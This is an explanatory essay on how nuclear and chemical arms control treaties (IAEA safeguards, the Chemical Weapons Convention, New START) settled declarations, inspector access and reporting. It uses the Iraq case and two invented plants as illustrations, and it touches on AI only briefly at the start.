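# How arms control treaties settled what inspectors may verify, and what that implies for AI

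## What has to be agreed before inspectors can verify anything?

In arms control, verification is how states check that other states keep their treaty promises. It usually combines reports that each state makes about itself with visits by inspectors, who compare the reports with what they find. Inspectors have only the rights that governments negotiated beforehand. Much of the bargaining is about limits on inspection, because a government that accepts it gives up some control over its territory and some protection for its military and commercial secrets. Any international agreement to inspect the development of artificial intelligence would need a similar bargain, and the nuclear and chemical treaties offer a long record of how governments have reached one.

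Negotiators must settle four things: what each state has to declare, where inspectors may go, what they may do there, and who receives the results. A weak agreement on one can undermine the others. Even inspectors with excellent instruments and access to any building need an account of what should be inside, and their findings change little unless they reach someone able to act on them.

### Three inspection systems

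The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked under its own statute since 1957. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection, which the agency calls safeguards. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states, approved the model for these agreements in April 1971. The agency published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

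The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All parties sit in its Conference and elect an Executive Council of 41 states. Its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. The Convention bans chemical weapons and requires states that have them to destroy them. It also covers civilian industry, because many of the ingredients have peaceful uses.

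New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear forces. They signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010 and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the document index of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear experts. The treaty had no international agency, and each country sent its own inspectors to the other. A standing body of both governments, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, settled questions about carrying out the treaty.

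| System | Parties | Subject | Duty to declare | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreements | The IAEA and each state without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in peaceful activities | Stocks of nuclear material, changes in them, and facility designs | IAEA inspectors whom the state has accepted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All states that join | Chemical weapons, and toxic chemicals in civilian use | Weapons and weapons plants on joining; relevant chemicals and facilities every year | OPCW Technical Secretariat |
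| New START | United States and Russia | Long-range nuclear forces | Data on each side's own forces, including flight data from missile launches | Each party's own inspectors |

### What the four answers look like in a treaty

Under the nuclear model, a state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It then reports any changes. It also supplies design information about its facilities. Paragraph 8 limits the agency to the "minimum amount of information and data consistent with carrying out its responsibilities". Safeguards do not apply to uranium that is still in a mine or an ore-processing plant.

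The Chemical Weapons Convention bans more than its reporting lists cover. It counts any toxic chemical, or any precursor used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Inspection of civilian industry, however, relies heavily on the Schedules, three lists of chemicals in an annex. A government that turned an unlisted chemical into a weapon would break the Convention, but the lists would not have helped anyone find it.

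Inspectors' access can be much narrower than the promise being verified. On routine visits, IAEA inspectors may go "only to the strategic points specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements" and to the accounting records. A strategic point is a place chosen because inspectors can measure or watch the flow of material there, such as the station where workers weigh drums of uranium on the way out.

Once there, inspectors may examine records, make their own measurements of nuclear material, check that instruments work, and use seals and cameras. The model also allows "other objective methods" that have been shown to be technically feasible, which leaves some room for new techniques. Inspectors may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so if they need a valve opened, they ask the operator. The state may send its own officials along, as long as they do not delay the inspectors.

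The inspected state has a right to the results, and the IAEA usually sends them within 60 days of an inspection, according to its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). The agency may not share what it learns with any other state, although it may give its Board the specific information the Board needs. At the OPCW, the Secretariat must tell the Executive Council about doubts it could not resolve with the state concerned. New START needed no rule for reporting results to the inspecting government, since the inspectors were its own people.

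### The layers, and why the bottom ones matter

Governments spread these answers over several documents. The treaty contains the promise and the duty to accept inspection. Annexes contain lists and procedures. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, has annexes on chemicals, verification and confidentiality. Separate arrangements cover a particular state or plant. In the nuclear system these are called subsidiary arrangements, and they have a general part on matters such as reporting deadlines and an attachment for each facility. A standing body decides questions as they come up.

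Much of what determines an inspector's daily work is settled outside the treaty. The model nuclear safeguards agreement confines routine inspections to strategic points but does not name any. Werner Ungerer, West Germany's representative in Vienna during the drafting, noted that the state and the IAEA would define them jointly, and he counted this among the guarantees against undue interference (Ungerer 1971, in *Safeguards*). Until the two sides agree on the points, inspectors checking the initial report may visit any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material, so reaching agreement narrows their access.

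Some of the drafters saw how much they had postponed. Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company wrote in the same 1971 collection that "a great deal has been left to the level of subsidiary arrangements", partly for lack of time, and that the way work on these arrangements was handled could easily alter the principles the committee had adopted.

Deadlines for reporting a new plant support his point. The model agreement requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility, and leaves the time limit to the subsidiary arrangements. For two decades the limit was 180 days before the material arrived, so a state could spend years building a plant without telling the IAEA. In 1992 the Board approved a different rule, under which a state must report a facility as soon as it decides to build it or authorises construction. The IAEA brought the rule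 into effect by exchanging letters with governments, without changing the underlying agreements. For finding secret plants early, this change to the subsidiary arrangements probably mattered more than most of the articles in the agreements themselves.

New START had the same structure on a smaller scale. One of its annexes covered telemetric information, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. On 7 February 2012, a year after the treaty entered into force, the Bilateral Consultative Commission reached an agreement on how much of this data each side had to hand over. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the Commission added agreements in September 2012 on equipment for playing back the data and on the use of equipment to detect tampering.

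Lower layers are attractive because they are easier to change, but the inspected state usually keeps some control over them. Paragraph 39 of the nuclear model allows the IAEA and the state to extend or change the subsidiary arrangements without amending the agreement, but both must consent. The chemical system adds an outside check, because the Executive Council must approve the verification arrangements that the Secretariat negotiates with a state. A cautious government therefore has reason to fight as hard over an attachment as over a treaty article, and it can do so with far less scrutiny.

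### Routine, special and challenge inspections

Inspections differ mainly in what triggers them. A routine inspection is a regular check of a declared site and requires no suspicion of a violation. Under the nuclear model, it is meant to confirm that the state's reports match its records, that material is where the state said it was, and that any discrepancies can be explained. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week for most others. It may also make some of these visits without notice.

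The IAEA may seek a special inspection when it considers the information it has from the state, including the findings of routine inspections, inadequate to do its job. The inspection is "special" because it goes beyond the agreed amount of routine inspection, the agreed places and records, or both. The agency must consult the state first, and it obtains the additional access "in agreement with the State". If the two disagree, the question can go to the Board or to arbitration, and when the Board finds that action is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay.

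Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another party's territory, declared or not, to settle a question of possible non-compliance. The inspected state may learn of the request only 12 hours before the team reaches its point of entry. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours, and neither the requesting nor the inspected state may vote. Once inspectors arrive, the host may still shield sensitive installations unrelated to the Convention, a practice known as managed access.

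### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what the state reported is accurate, and complete if the state reported everything it should have. If a state reports 200 drums, inspectors can check correctness by counting and weighing them. Completeness is harder to check because an undeclared drum could be anywhere in the country.

The IAEA holds that comprehensive agreements legally cover all nuclear material subject to safeguards, whether or not the state has declared it. At first, though, it lacked adequate means to check for undeclared material. In 1993, after the discovery of undeclared nuclear work in some states with these agreements, it began a programme to improve its ability to verify that declarations were complete. A later IAEA brochure describes the aim as credible assurance about declared material and also about "the absence of undeclared material and activities".

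"Undeclared", however, is a technical term for anything a state failed to report although its agreement required it to. A declaration can therefore be complete even if it omits things another government would like to know about, as long as no rule requires the state to report them.

### An invented factory

The Norvale works is an imaginary plant in a state that has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Norvale turns low-enriched uranium into reactor fuel in one hall and makes precision metal tubes in another. Most of the tubes hold fuel pellets. The rest are rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or, if the operator continues for long enough, for bombs. Lorries take the rotors to a building site in the hills.

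The state declares every kilogram of uranium at Norvale. It also hands over design information, which has to describe the equipment that uses, produces or processes nuclear material. No uranium has ever entered the second hall, so the design information does not have to cover the rotor machines there. The state and the IAEA sensibly choose the fuel store and the weighing stations in the first hall as the strategic points, because that is where the uranium goes.

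The inspectors have enough time. The nuclear model sets a ceiling on routine inspection by converting uranium into "effective kilograms", the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. If Norvale handles 400 tonnes a year at 4% enrichment, that gives 400,000 × 0.04², or 640 effective kilograms. For a plant of this type the ceiling is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram. That comes to 356, close to one inspector on site every day of the year. They would spend those days checking the uranium's records, weight and seals. Even a swab of the second hall would find no traces of uranium.

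After each inspection, the state receives the results. The formal conclusion for each accounting area is the amount of material unaccounted for over a given period, with its margin of error. Norvale's figure is near zero, and it is correct. A neighbouring government that suspects a weapons programme cannot see the inspectors' working papers, which contain nothing about rotors anyway.

Everyone here has done the job honestly, and the declaration is correct and complete. Any breach would involve the enrichment plant in the hills. Norvale must report such a plant, but under the old 180-day rule it could build most of it before it had to tell the IAEA. Under the 1992 rule, not reporting the plant is a violation from the day Norvale decides to build it. The IAEA still has to find out, though, and the best clue is in a hall that its inspectors walk past. The agency could ask for a special inspection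 if it had a reason to, but Norvale's records don't give it one.

Requiring a state to declare more lets inspectors check more with the same instruments. The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement whose model text the Board approved in 1997, requires a state to report certain nuclear-related manufacturing, including the making of centrifuge rotor tubes. If Norvale's government accepted it, it would have to declare the second hall. Inspectors already at the fuel plant could then ask to enter the hall, normally on two hours' notice, under the protocol's provision for visits, called complementary access.

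## Why were nuclear inspectors confined to declared material in 1971?

The rules that kept inspectors out of Norvale's second hall came from a committee that met in Vienna between June 1970 and March 1971. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had just entered into force, but nobody had written the safeguards agreement that its members without nuclear weapons were supposed to sign. The Board of Governors opened the drafting to every member state, and nearly 50 took part. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Ready for Negotiation* (1971), they finished after 82 meetings and settled every difficult point without a vote. They were in a hurry because most states that had ratified the treaty had to conclude their agreements by the end of February 1972.

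Five participants, including Ungerer, published accounts of the committee in the same magazine that year. Their accounts show that they were pleased with the result. Ozga (2001), in *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, examined the committee's records of who had proposed what and found much more resistance to inspection than the five had reported.

### What the two sides wanted

The IAEA had run a safeguards system since 1965. It covered particular plants or shipments, usually because the supplying country had insisted, and it set no limit on where inspectors could go inside a plant. The new treaty would extend inspection to the whole civilian nuclear industry of countries such as West Germany and Japan, while exempting the states that had nuclear weapons. The countries facing inspection therefore expected a burden that some of their competitors would escape, and they worried that inspectors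 would learn commercial secrets.

West Germany had the most leverage, since the treaty could hardly succeed without it. In November 1969 West Germany set out its conditions for ratifying. It wanted an agreement between the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's own nuclear inspectorate, that left Euratom's work intact, inspectors who followed the flow of material at "strategic points", and a fair division of the costs. Japan had similar aims. Ryukichi Imai, whose friends in Japanese industry and government had worked closely with the committee, argued that safeguards should "detect and thereby deter" and need not catch anyone in the act. He wanted to divide the nuclear industry into blocks and leave normal business inside each block undisturbed.

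The Soviet Union wanted international inspectors in West German plants and dismissed Euratom's checks as self-inspection. It at first rejected strategic points, but Ozga found that it changed its position after the West Germans convinced it that they would not join the treaty otherwise. The United States wanted strong safeguards that did not interfere with its nuclear trade. After accepting the West German approach, it promoted that approach over the IAEA's protests. American representatives also told an IAEA official that the agency did not need to search for secret plants, because the United States would provide information when necessary.

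Under the strategic points formula, inspectors would not normally go to "every portion of a plant", as Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission, another of the five, put it. This kept West Germany's and Japan's sensitive processes out of sight. A state could ask for a separate accounting area around a secret process step, so that inspectors measured what went in and what came out. The formula also gave the United States and the Soviet Union international measurement of all of West Germany's civilian nuclear material. Kratzer stressed that the IAEA would make its own measurements rather than simply take a state's word.

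The committee rejected some of what the industrial states asked for. Japan proposed abolishing unannounced inspections, Italy wanted to leave blueprints out of the design information, and West Germany wanted to limit inspectors to the strategic points unless a state reported an abnormal loss. The final agreement had inspectors track nuclear material closely and gave them little reason to go anywhere else.

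### The operative paragraphs

Paragraph 2 of the model agreement gives the IAEA the right and the obligation "to ensure that safeguards will be applied" to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to weapons. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2024) reads this as two duties, to make sure that safeguards cover everything and to check that nobody diverts the material they cover. The Director General's draft had described safeguards as a means to prevent diversion, but Australia objected that only a state could do that, and the committee settled on verifying.

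Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The Director General's first draft already included this, but the industrial states wanted more. The final text also requires the agency to avoid hampering a country's economic development and to respect prudent management practices. If a state regards some design information as especially sensitive, it can insist that the agency examine it on the state's own premises. Hungary warned that too much emphasis on keeping inspection light could make it less effective.

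Paragraph 28 sets the technical objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. Because the paragraph includes "purposes unknown", inspectors do not have to prove what a state did with missing material. The word "diversion" is less helpful to them because it ordinarily suggests that the material was somewhere they already knew about.

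Paragraph 76 sets out where inspectors may go on each kind of visit. Its last part allows a state in "unusual circumstances" to tighten these limits further, as long as it promptly makes arrangements that let the agency do its job. South Africa had asked for a right to suspend access for reasons of health, safety or security. To go beyond the ordinary limits, the agency must request a special inspection under paragraph 73.

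The committee gave the agency little to base such a request on. It rejected a proposal to let the IAEA use all available information about where a state kept its nuclear material. Australia worried that if one country accused a rival of stockpiling weapons-grade fuel, the agency would have to open something like a police investigation on the accuser's word. The fear was reasonable, but the decision left the IAEA depending mainly on what the inspected state told it.

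Negotiators also disagreed about the stage of uranium processing at which safeguards should begin. The United States and the IAEA's staff wanted to start with uranium concentrate, the product of an ore mill. South Africa, a uranium producer that later built six nuclear weapons outside the treaty, refused. Under the compromise in paragraph 34, full safeguards start only when the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

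### What material accounting can catch

Paragraph 28 does not define a significant quantity. The IAEA's advisory group on safeguards began working out criteria in 1975. The IAEA's glossary now describes a significant quantity as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment before use in a bomb.

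The invented Norvale works shows how inspectors use the figure. They close a balance for each accounting area:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose Norvale opens the year with 50 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%, receives 400 tonnes, ships 395 and counts 54.6 at the end. It should have 55 tonnes, so 400 kg is unaccounted for. That much could be missing without any theft, because uranium sticks to pipes and ends up in scrap, and every scale has some error.

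Suppose a year's measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3% of throughput, or 1,200 kg. The gap of 400 kg is well within that. At 4% enrichment, one significant quantity is 1,875 kg of uranium (75 kg ÷ 0.04). The inspectors might raise an alarm only when the gap exceeds about 1,970 kg, which would happen by chance one year in twenty at a plant where nothing had been removed. If an operator removed exactly one significant quantity over the year, the chance of an alarm would be slightly less than half. It would reach 95% only if the operator removed about 3,950 kg, or roughly two significant quantities.

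Besides using the annual balance, inspectors count fuel assemblies. An assembly for a large reactor holds about 470 kg of uranium, so an operator who took four would leave four gaps in the rack. Seals, cameras and more frequent balances help with other material. Measurement uncertainty is a bigger problem in larger plants, though. In a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

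Better scales would improve all of these figures, but they would not detect uranium that is never recorded. If Norvale's owners send 20 tonnes from a domestic mine straight to the secret plant in the hills, none of it enters the equation, and the material unaccounted for is still 400 kg.

### What Iraq had hidden by 1991

Iraq was a party to the treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers there than any safeguards agreement did. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes what the IAEA's inspectors found.

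Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at its Tuwaitha research centre, and IAEA inspectors had been visiting them. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium from uranium they had irradiated in secret, run electromagnetic enrichment equipment and worked on neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction in a bomb. Elsewhere in the country, Iraq had plants, some already operating, for converting uranium, enriching it by two methods and developing the weapon itself.

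A surprising amount of this was outside Iraq's reporting duties.

| What Iraq did | Did it have to tell the IAEA? |
|---|---|
| Separated plutonium and enriched uranium in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha | Yes |
| Converted uranium at Al Jesira and enriched it at Tarmiya | Yes |
| Produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim | No, because the concentrate had not reached the purity set in paragraph 34 |
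| Made parts for centrifuges and electromagnetic separators | No, because the work involved no nuclear material |
| Imported centrifuge components and specialised power supplies | No, and the exporting countries did not have to report them either |
| Built large plants at Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer | Not until 180 days before nuclear material arrived |

Iraq broke its agreement by concealing nuclear material, and its weapons programme broke the treaty whether or not Iraq had to report each part of it. The activities in the "no" rows still matter because they were the most likely to have revealed the programme early.

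The 1971 system worked as intended for the large amounts of uranium concentrate that Iraq bought from Niger and Portugal. Iraq declared this material and did not divert it. For its secret programme, it used concentrate produced at Al Qaim from its own ore. None of this concentrate appeared in any account, though Al Qaim produced several times the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that the IAEA counts as one significant quantity. The drafters had assumed that a state wanting a bomb would take material from its inspected plants, and they gave little thought to a second, hidden industry.

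The informal American assurance of 1970–71 also failed. At least one government had suspected Tarmiya before the war, and several were tracking and intercepting Iraq's purchases for its centrifuges, but none of them gave the IAEA any evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip would have been enough to justify a special inspection. The agency would have needed much stronger evidence than a suspicion about one site.

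They blame both the text and the way the IAEA applied it. The agency rarely used its continuing right to recheck the design of declared plants, and it did not systematically review published information. Better use of existing rights might have revealed something at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were working next to the secret laboratories. It seems less likely to have led them to Al Jesira. Soon afterwards, the Board began the reforms that produced the Additional Protocol.

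### Did the agreement already cover undeclared material?

Iraq almost certainly had to declare the plutonium it separated. Lawyers disagree about whether the IAEA may investigate possible omissions from a state's declaration, and draw conclusions about them, when the state has accepted only the 1971 model agreement.

For a long time, the conventional view was that the IAEA had no authority over undeclared material. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Americans who had served as IAEA inspectors said publicly that their job was limited to what Iraq had declared. In the 1990s the IAEA's Board took the opposite view, and the agency has held to it. IAEA (2014) placed its plan to design inspections around a state's nuclear programme as a whole "within the existing legal framework". Some member states used the discussion of the plan to challenge the agency's authority over undeclared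 material. Laura Rockwood, who had long headed the safeguards section of the IAEA's legal office, defended that authority in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (Arms Control Today). Daniel Joyner, a law professor, praised her analysis but disputed her conclusion in *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (Arms Control Law, 2014).

The wording supports Rockwood's reading more plainly. Paragraph 2 obliges the agency to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" material. Paragraph 73 also fits this reading better, since a power to go beyond the usual places would have little use if inspectors were only meant to check what a state had listed. The detailed procedures in the second half of the model agreement support Joyner's reading, since nearly all of them deal with declared material. If the drafters had wanted the agency to look for undeclared material, it is odd that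 they gave it so few means to do so.

Both sides appeal to the negotiating history, which is mixed. Italy came close to stating the narrow reading when it told the committee that "we cannot conceive of a situation where the Agency would have to concern itself" with material a state had not put on its own inventory. But the committee did not accept Italy's proposal to let each state decide what belonged on the inventory, which points toward the broad reading. The rejection of outside information points toward the narrow reading, as does an American explanation, from the negotiation of the treaty itself, that its safeguards article applied to declared facilities and was not aimed at finding secret ones.

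In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), Joyner fairly objects that the history Rockwood cited contains little on what any state other than the United States thought in 1970–71. He prefers the second volume of the study by Rosenthal and colleagues, which covers the talks of 1996–97 and reports the views of many governments. That volume concludes that the Additional Protocol's existence suggests "politically, if not also legally" that the agency lacked the protocol's powers without it.

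This conclusion helps him less than he claims, because it is about particular tools, such as the right to visit new kinds of places. A government could think those tools needed a new agreement and still accept that the agency already had a duty to look for undeclared material. The study also reports that states assumed new authority was needed partly to avoid a long and inconclusive argument over which measures required it. Its first volume states that the basic undertakings of the 1971 model cover completeness as well as correctness.

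Even if the older records were fuller, they could prove only so much. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, drafting history is a supplementary aid, used to confirm a reading or to resolve an unclear one. The committee took no votes, so the defeat of a proposal does not show how many states opposed it or why. Peter Kelly, a British delegate, recalled that informal consultation "came to count for more and more", with delegates settling problems in the lounge and in nearby restaurants, presumably without minutes. Imai wrote that on a number of occasions "not everyone concerned shared the same understanding about what he has agreed to write", so the delegates may not have had a common intention. The model is also only a template, and many governments signed agreements based on it years later.

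The records show fairly clearly that the committee knew it was withholding information and access, and why, but they don't show that it agreed to let undeclared material go unexamined. The IAEA's authority is better supported by the words of paragraphs 2 and 73, and by the Board's practice since the early 1990s, than by anything the delegates of 1970–71 can be shown to have intended. The argument matters most where a state has a sizeable nuclear programme and no Additional Protocol. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, six treaty members without nuclear weapons but with more than one nuclear facility had not adopted one as of March 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico.

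## Who drew up the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, and how do they change?

Nuclear negotiators could tie inspection to a few materials that almost nobody handles outside the nuclear industry. This was harder for chemical weapons, because many of the ingredients also go into pesticides, medicines, plastics and paint. About 40 governments negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, from the early 1970s until September 1992. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990) describes the talks at the end of 1989, when negotiators had settled most of the treaty's structure but few of its numbers.

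### A ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors

The Convention bans chemicals by purpose, a rule specialists call the general-purpose criterion, so it also covers agents invented after the treaty was signed. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack, according to DOSH's *Risalah Konvensyen Pensenjataan Kimia* (2025), a Malaysian government leaflet that reprints them from the treaty.

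The three Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex that contains them, in the copy hosted by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists). An earlier draft from the Conference on Disarmament described the listed precursors as ones "identified for monitoring". Thousands of plants around the world could in principle make something dangerous, and Bernauer thought it wasteful, perhaps impossible, to treat them all alike. The delegations therefore sorted chemicals by the risk they posed to the treaty.

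The criteria for listing a chemical leave room for judgement. Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical is a candidate for Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled list, if a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It also qualifies as a candidate if it poses a high risk for another reason, such as having a structure very close to that of an agent already on the list. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no commercial use.

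India's national authority for the Convention publishes the criteria for Schedules 2 and 3 in its *Annexure on Chemicals*. A precursor can go into Schedule 2 if it is used in the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical or a toxic chemical in Schedule 2. Schedule 3 is for chemicals that states have produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, that are toxic enough to serve as weapons, or that matter for making chemicals on the stricter lists. A further criterion is that industry may produce the chemical in large quantities for permitted purposes.

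Past use as a weapon therefore counts towards both the strictest list and the loosest one. Several gases that armies used in the First World War are in Schedule 3 because industry now makes millions of tonnes of them a year. A chemical's place on the lists also depends partly on how many plants inspectors can cope with. Bernauer wrote that a precursor made in enormous quantities might have to go into Schedule 3, however important it was for weapons, because Schedule 2 inspections would strain the new organisation or interfere too much with trade.

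### How the delegations filled the lists

The basic scheme, which Sweden proposed in 1985, put chemicals into three groups by risk, each with its own rules for declaration and inspection. The committee adopted the approach the following year, and much of the later argument was about quantities.

Schedule 1 was hard to negotiate because some of its chemicals have medical uses. The negotiators agreed that each state could hold no more than one tonne in total and could make it only in a single small plant. The United States wanted laboratories to be able to make small amounts elsewhere. The Soviet Union and its allies resisted until 1987 or 1988, when they accepted an exception for a chemical used to treat cancer. In 1989, after private talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, the committee agreed on wider exceptions, with limits of 100 grams and 10 kilograms a year for each laboratory.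 Both limits became part of the treaty.

For Schedule 2, the United States argued that only a militarily significant quantity could threaten a country's security. It suggested that plants handling up to 1 tonne a year should declare nothing, those handling 1 to 10 tonnes should make declarations, and those handling more should be inspected. East Germany replied that nobody could define a militarily significant quantity, since it depended on the agent, the operation and the theatre of war. It proposed starting from one tonne of the most effective Schedule 1 agent and calculating how much of each precursor would yield an equivalent amount, which would have given every precursor its own threshold.

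The final thresholds for Schedule 2 precursors, 1 tonne for declaration and 10 tonnes for inspection, are the American ones. The 30-tonne threshold for declaring a Schedule 3 plant is also American. The toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 have much lower thresholds, which is closer to the East German idea that stronger substances need smaller thresholds.

The delegations also dropped a fourth list. Its supporters wanted it to cover chemicals as poisonous as known agents but with no history as weapons, partly because a plant equipped to handle them could switch quickly to making agents. Western companies objected that pharmaceutical laboratories worked with such substances and that there might be thousands of them, many of unknown toxicity. In 1989 the committee replaced the fourth list with a new part of Schedule 2. The delegations could then agree on only one chemical for it, but the final treaty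 lists three there.

The lists therefore mainly cover past threats. A fourth list might not have included the Novichok nerve agents, which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, because a government is unlikely to propose listing an agent it is keeping secret.

### What the chemical industry wanted

Part of the American chemical industry had made poison gas in the First World War, and it successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. By the 1970s the big companies wanted no part in chemical weapons. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces the change to the public outcry over napalm and Agent Orange in Vietnam. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began supporting a ban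 in 1978 because it no longer had weapons business to lose and preferred to help write the rules.

The Association formally committed itself to the treaty in October 1987, but it opposed any expansion of the planned inspections and asked for protection of commercial secrets. Industry associations from Europe and Japan took similar positions. The Association also set up a working group of senior executives from ten companies, who met regularly with American officials. In September 1989 companies and governments met in Canberra, where the world's chemical industry jointly endorsed a ban for the first time. They then set up a forum in Geneva to advise the negotiators. Will Carpenter, who chaired the American working group, later claimed that it had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what the treaty needed technically.

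The companies' knowledge did matter, because few people had tried the draft's inspection procedures. The Netherlands held a trial inspection as part of a workshop in 1986. The Soviet Union proposed wider experiments in February 1988, and the committee wrote guidelines that year. By the end of 1989, 18 governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Brazil and Japan, had reported the results of trials, most of them at civilian plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals.

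The trials showed that inspectors had trouble deciding which part of a site counted as the facility when a plant made many products with the same equipment. They also showed that checking company records could reduce the need for sampling, which companies disliked. The model for agreements with individual plants needed rewriting, and inspectors had no settled way to resolve an anomaly. Japan suggested dividing an inspection into steps and ending it early if a step turned up no problems.

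However, governments ran these trials in factories on their own territory. They could learn how long an inspection takes and what the records show, but not how a company would react to an inspector from a rival country. The delegations planned international trials as the next stage. They left the protection of secrets mainly to a separate annex on confidentiality.

### When a plant has to report, and when inspectors may come

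The Office of Technology Assessment set out the final thresholds in 1993, the year governments signed the Convention. Quantities are per year.

| Category | Declare above | Inspect above | Notice | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, in laboratories for research or medicine | 100 g | 100 g | 24 hours | Set in an agreement for the site |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
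| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Ostrey is a hypothetical plant in a state that has joined the Convention. It makes a solvent for ballpoint pen ink, which is in Schedule 2 because it is also a weapons precursor. In its first year Ostrey makes 700 kg, so the government does not have to declare the plant. In its second year it makes 4 tonnes, so the government must report the plant's output and its expected output for the following year to the OPCW, but inspectors still have no right to a routine visit.

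In the third year Ostrey makes 12 tonnes and crosses the inspection threshold. Inspectors make an initial visit, and the government and the OPCW negotiate an agreement on how inspections at Ostrey will run, unless both decide they don't need one. After that, inspectors may make up to two routine inspections of the plant a year. The Schedule 2 rules cover processing and consumption as well as production, so an ink company that buys 3 tonnes of the solvent and mixes it into ink must also appear in the declaration.

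Ostrey's owners then add a Schedule 3 chemical. They can make 25 tonnes a year without a declaration. At 40 tonnes the government must declare the plant, and at 250 tonnes inspectors may select it at random for inspection. A customer that uses all 250 tonnes has nothing to report, because among companies only producers have reporting duties for Schedule 3 chemicals. The government separately reports imports and exports.

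Finally, suppose Ostrey's manager uses a spare reactor to make 500 kg of a new nerve agent that is on none of the lists. From the first batch, he and the plant are taking part in a breach of the Convention, but the agent does not add to any figure the government must report. Inspectors might notice something odd in that reactor, but only because they had come to Ostrey to check the ink solvent.

### Plants with no listed chemicals

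At the end of 1989 the draft provided for no routine inspections of Schedule 3 plants, and a plant that handled none of the listed chemicals would not have to report. To fill this gap, West Germany had proposed in 1988 that each government give the OPCW a register of its chemical plants above a certain size. The organisation would pick some at random and send inspectors for a few hours at short notice, only to confirm that the plant was not making undeclared chemicals from the lists. A West German trial in June 1989 suggested that such a visit could work.

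Delegations disagreed about who should choose which plants to inspect. Critics said that random selection would send inspectors to thousands of irrelevant factories. They also feared that letting the Secretariat choose would cast doubt on its independence. Britain proposed that governments choose instead, within a quota, and that inspections cover military sites as well as industry. Some delegations saw this as a challenge inspection under a milder name. Others saw no need for extra inspections until the rules for challenge inspections were final.

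The chemical companies helped settle whether there should be such inspections. In June 1991 the American association and its counterparts abroad, which had earlier resisted more inspection, urged the negotiators to open every plant capable of making agents or precursors to random visits. Most plants making listed chemicals were in Western countries, so covering more plants would spread the burden among more competitors. The chance of a visit to any one plant would be small. The companies' support was conditional on procedures that protected their business interests.

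The US government at first favoured the idea, then worried that it would expose some sensitive military sites that produced or stored listed chemicals. American negotiators narrowed the definition of the plants it would cover, and some developing countries pushed in the same direction to protect their young chemical industries. In this case governments, not companies, limited the coverage.

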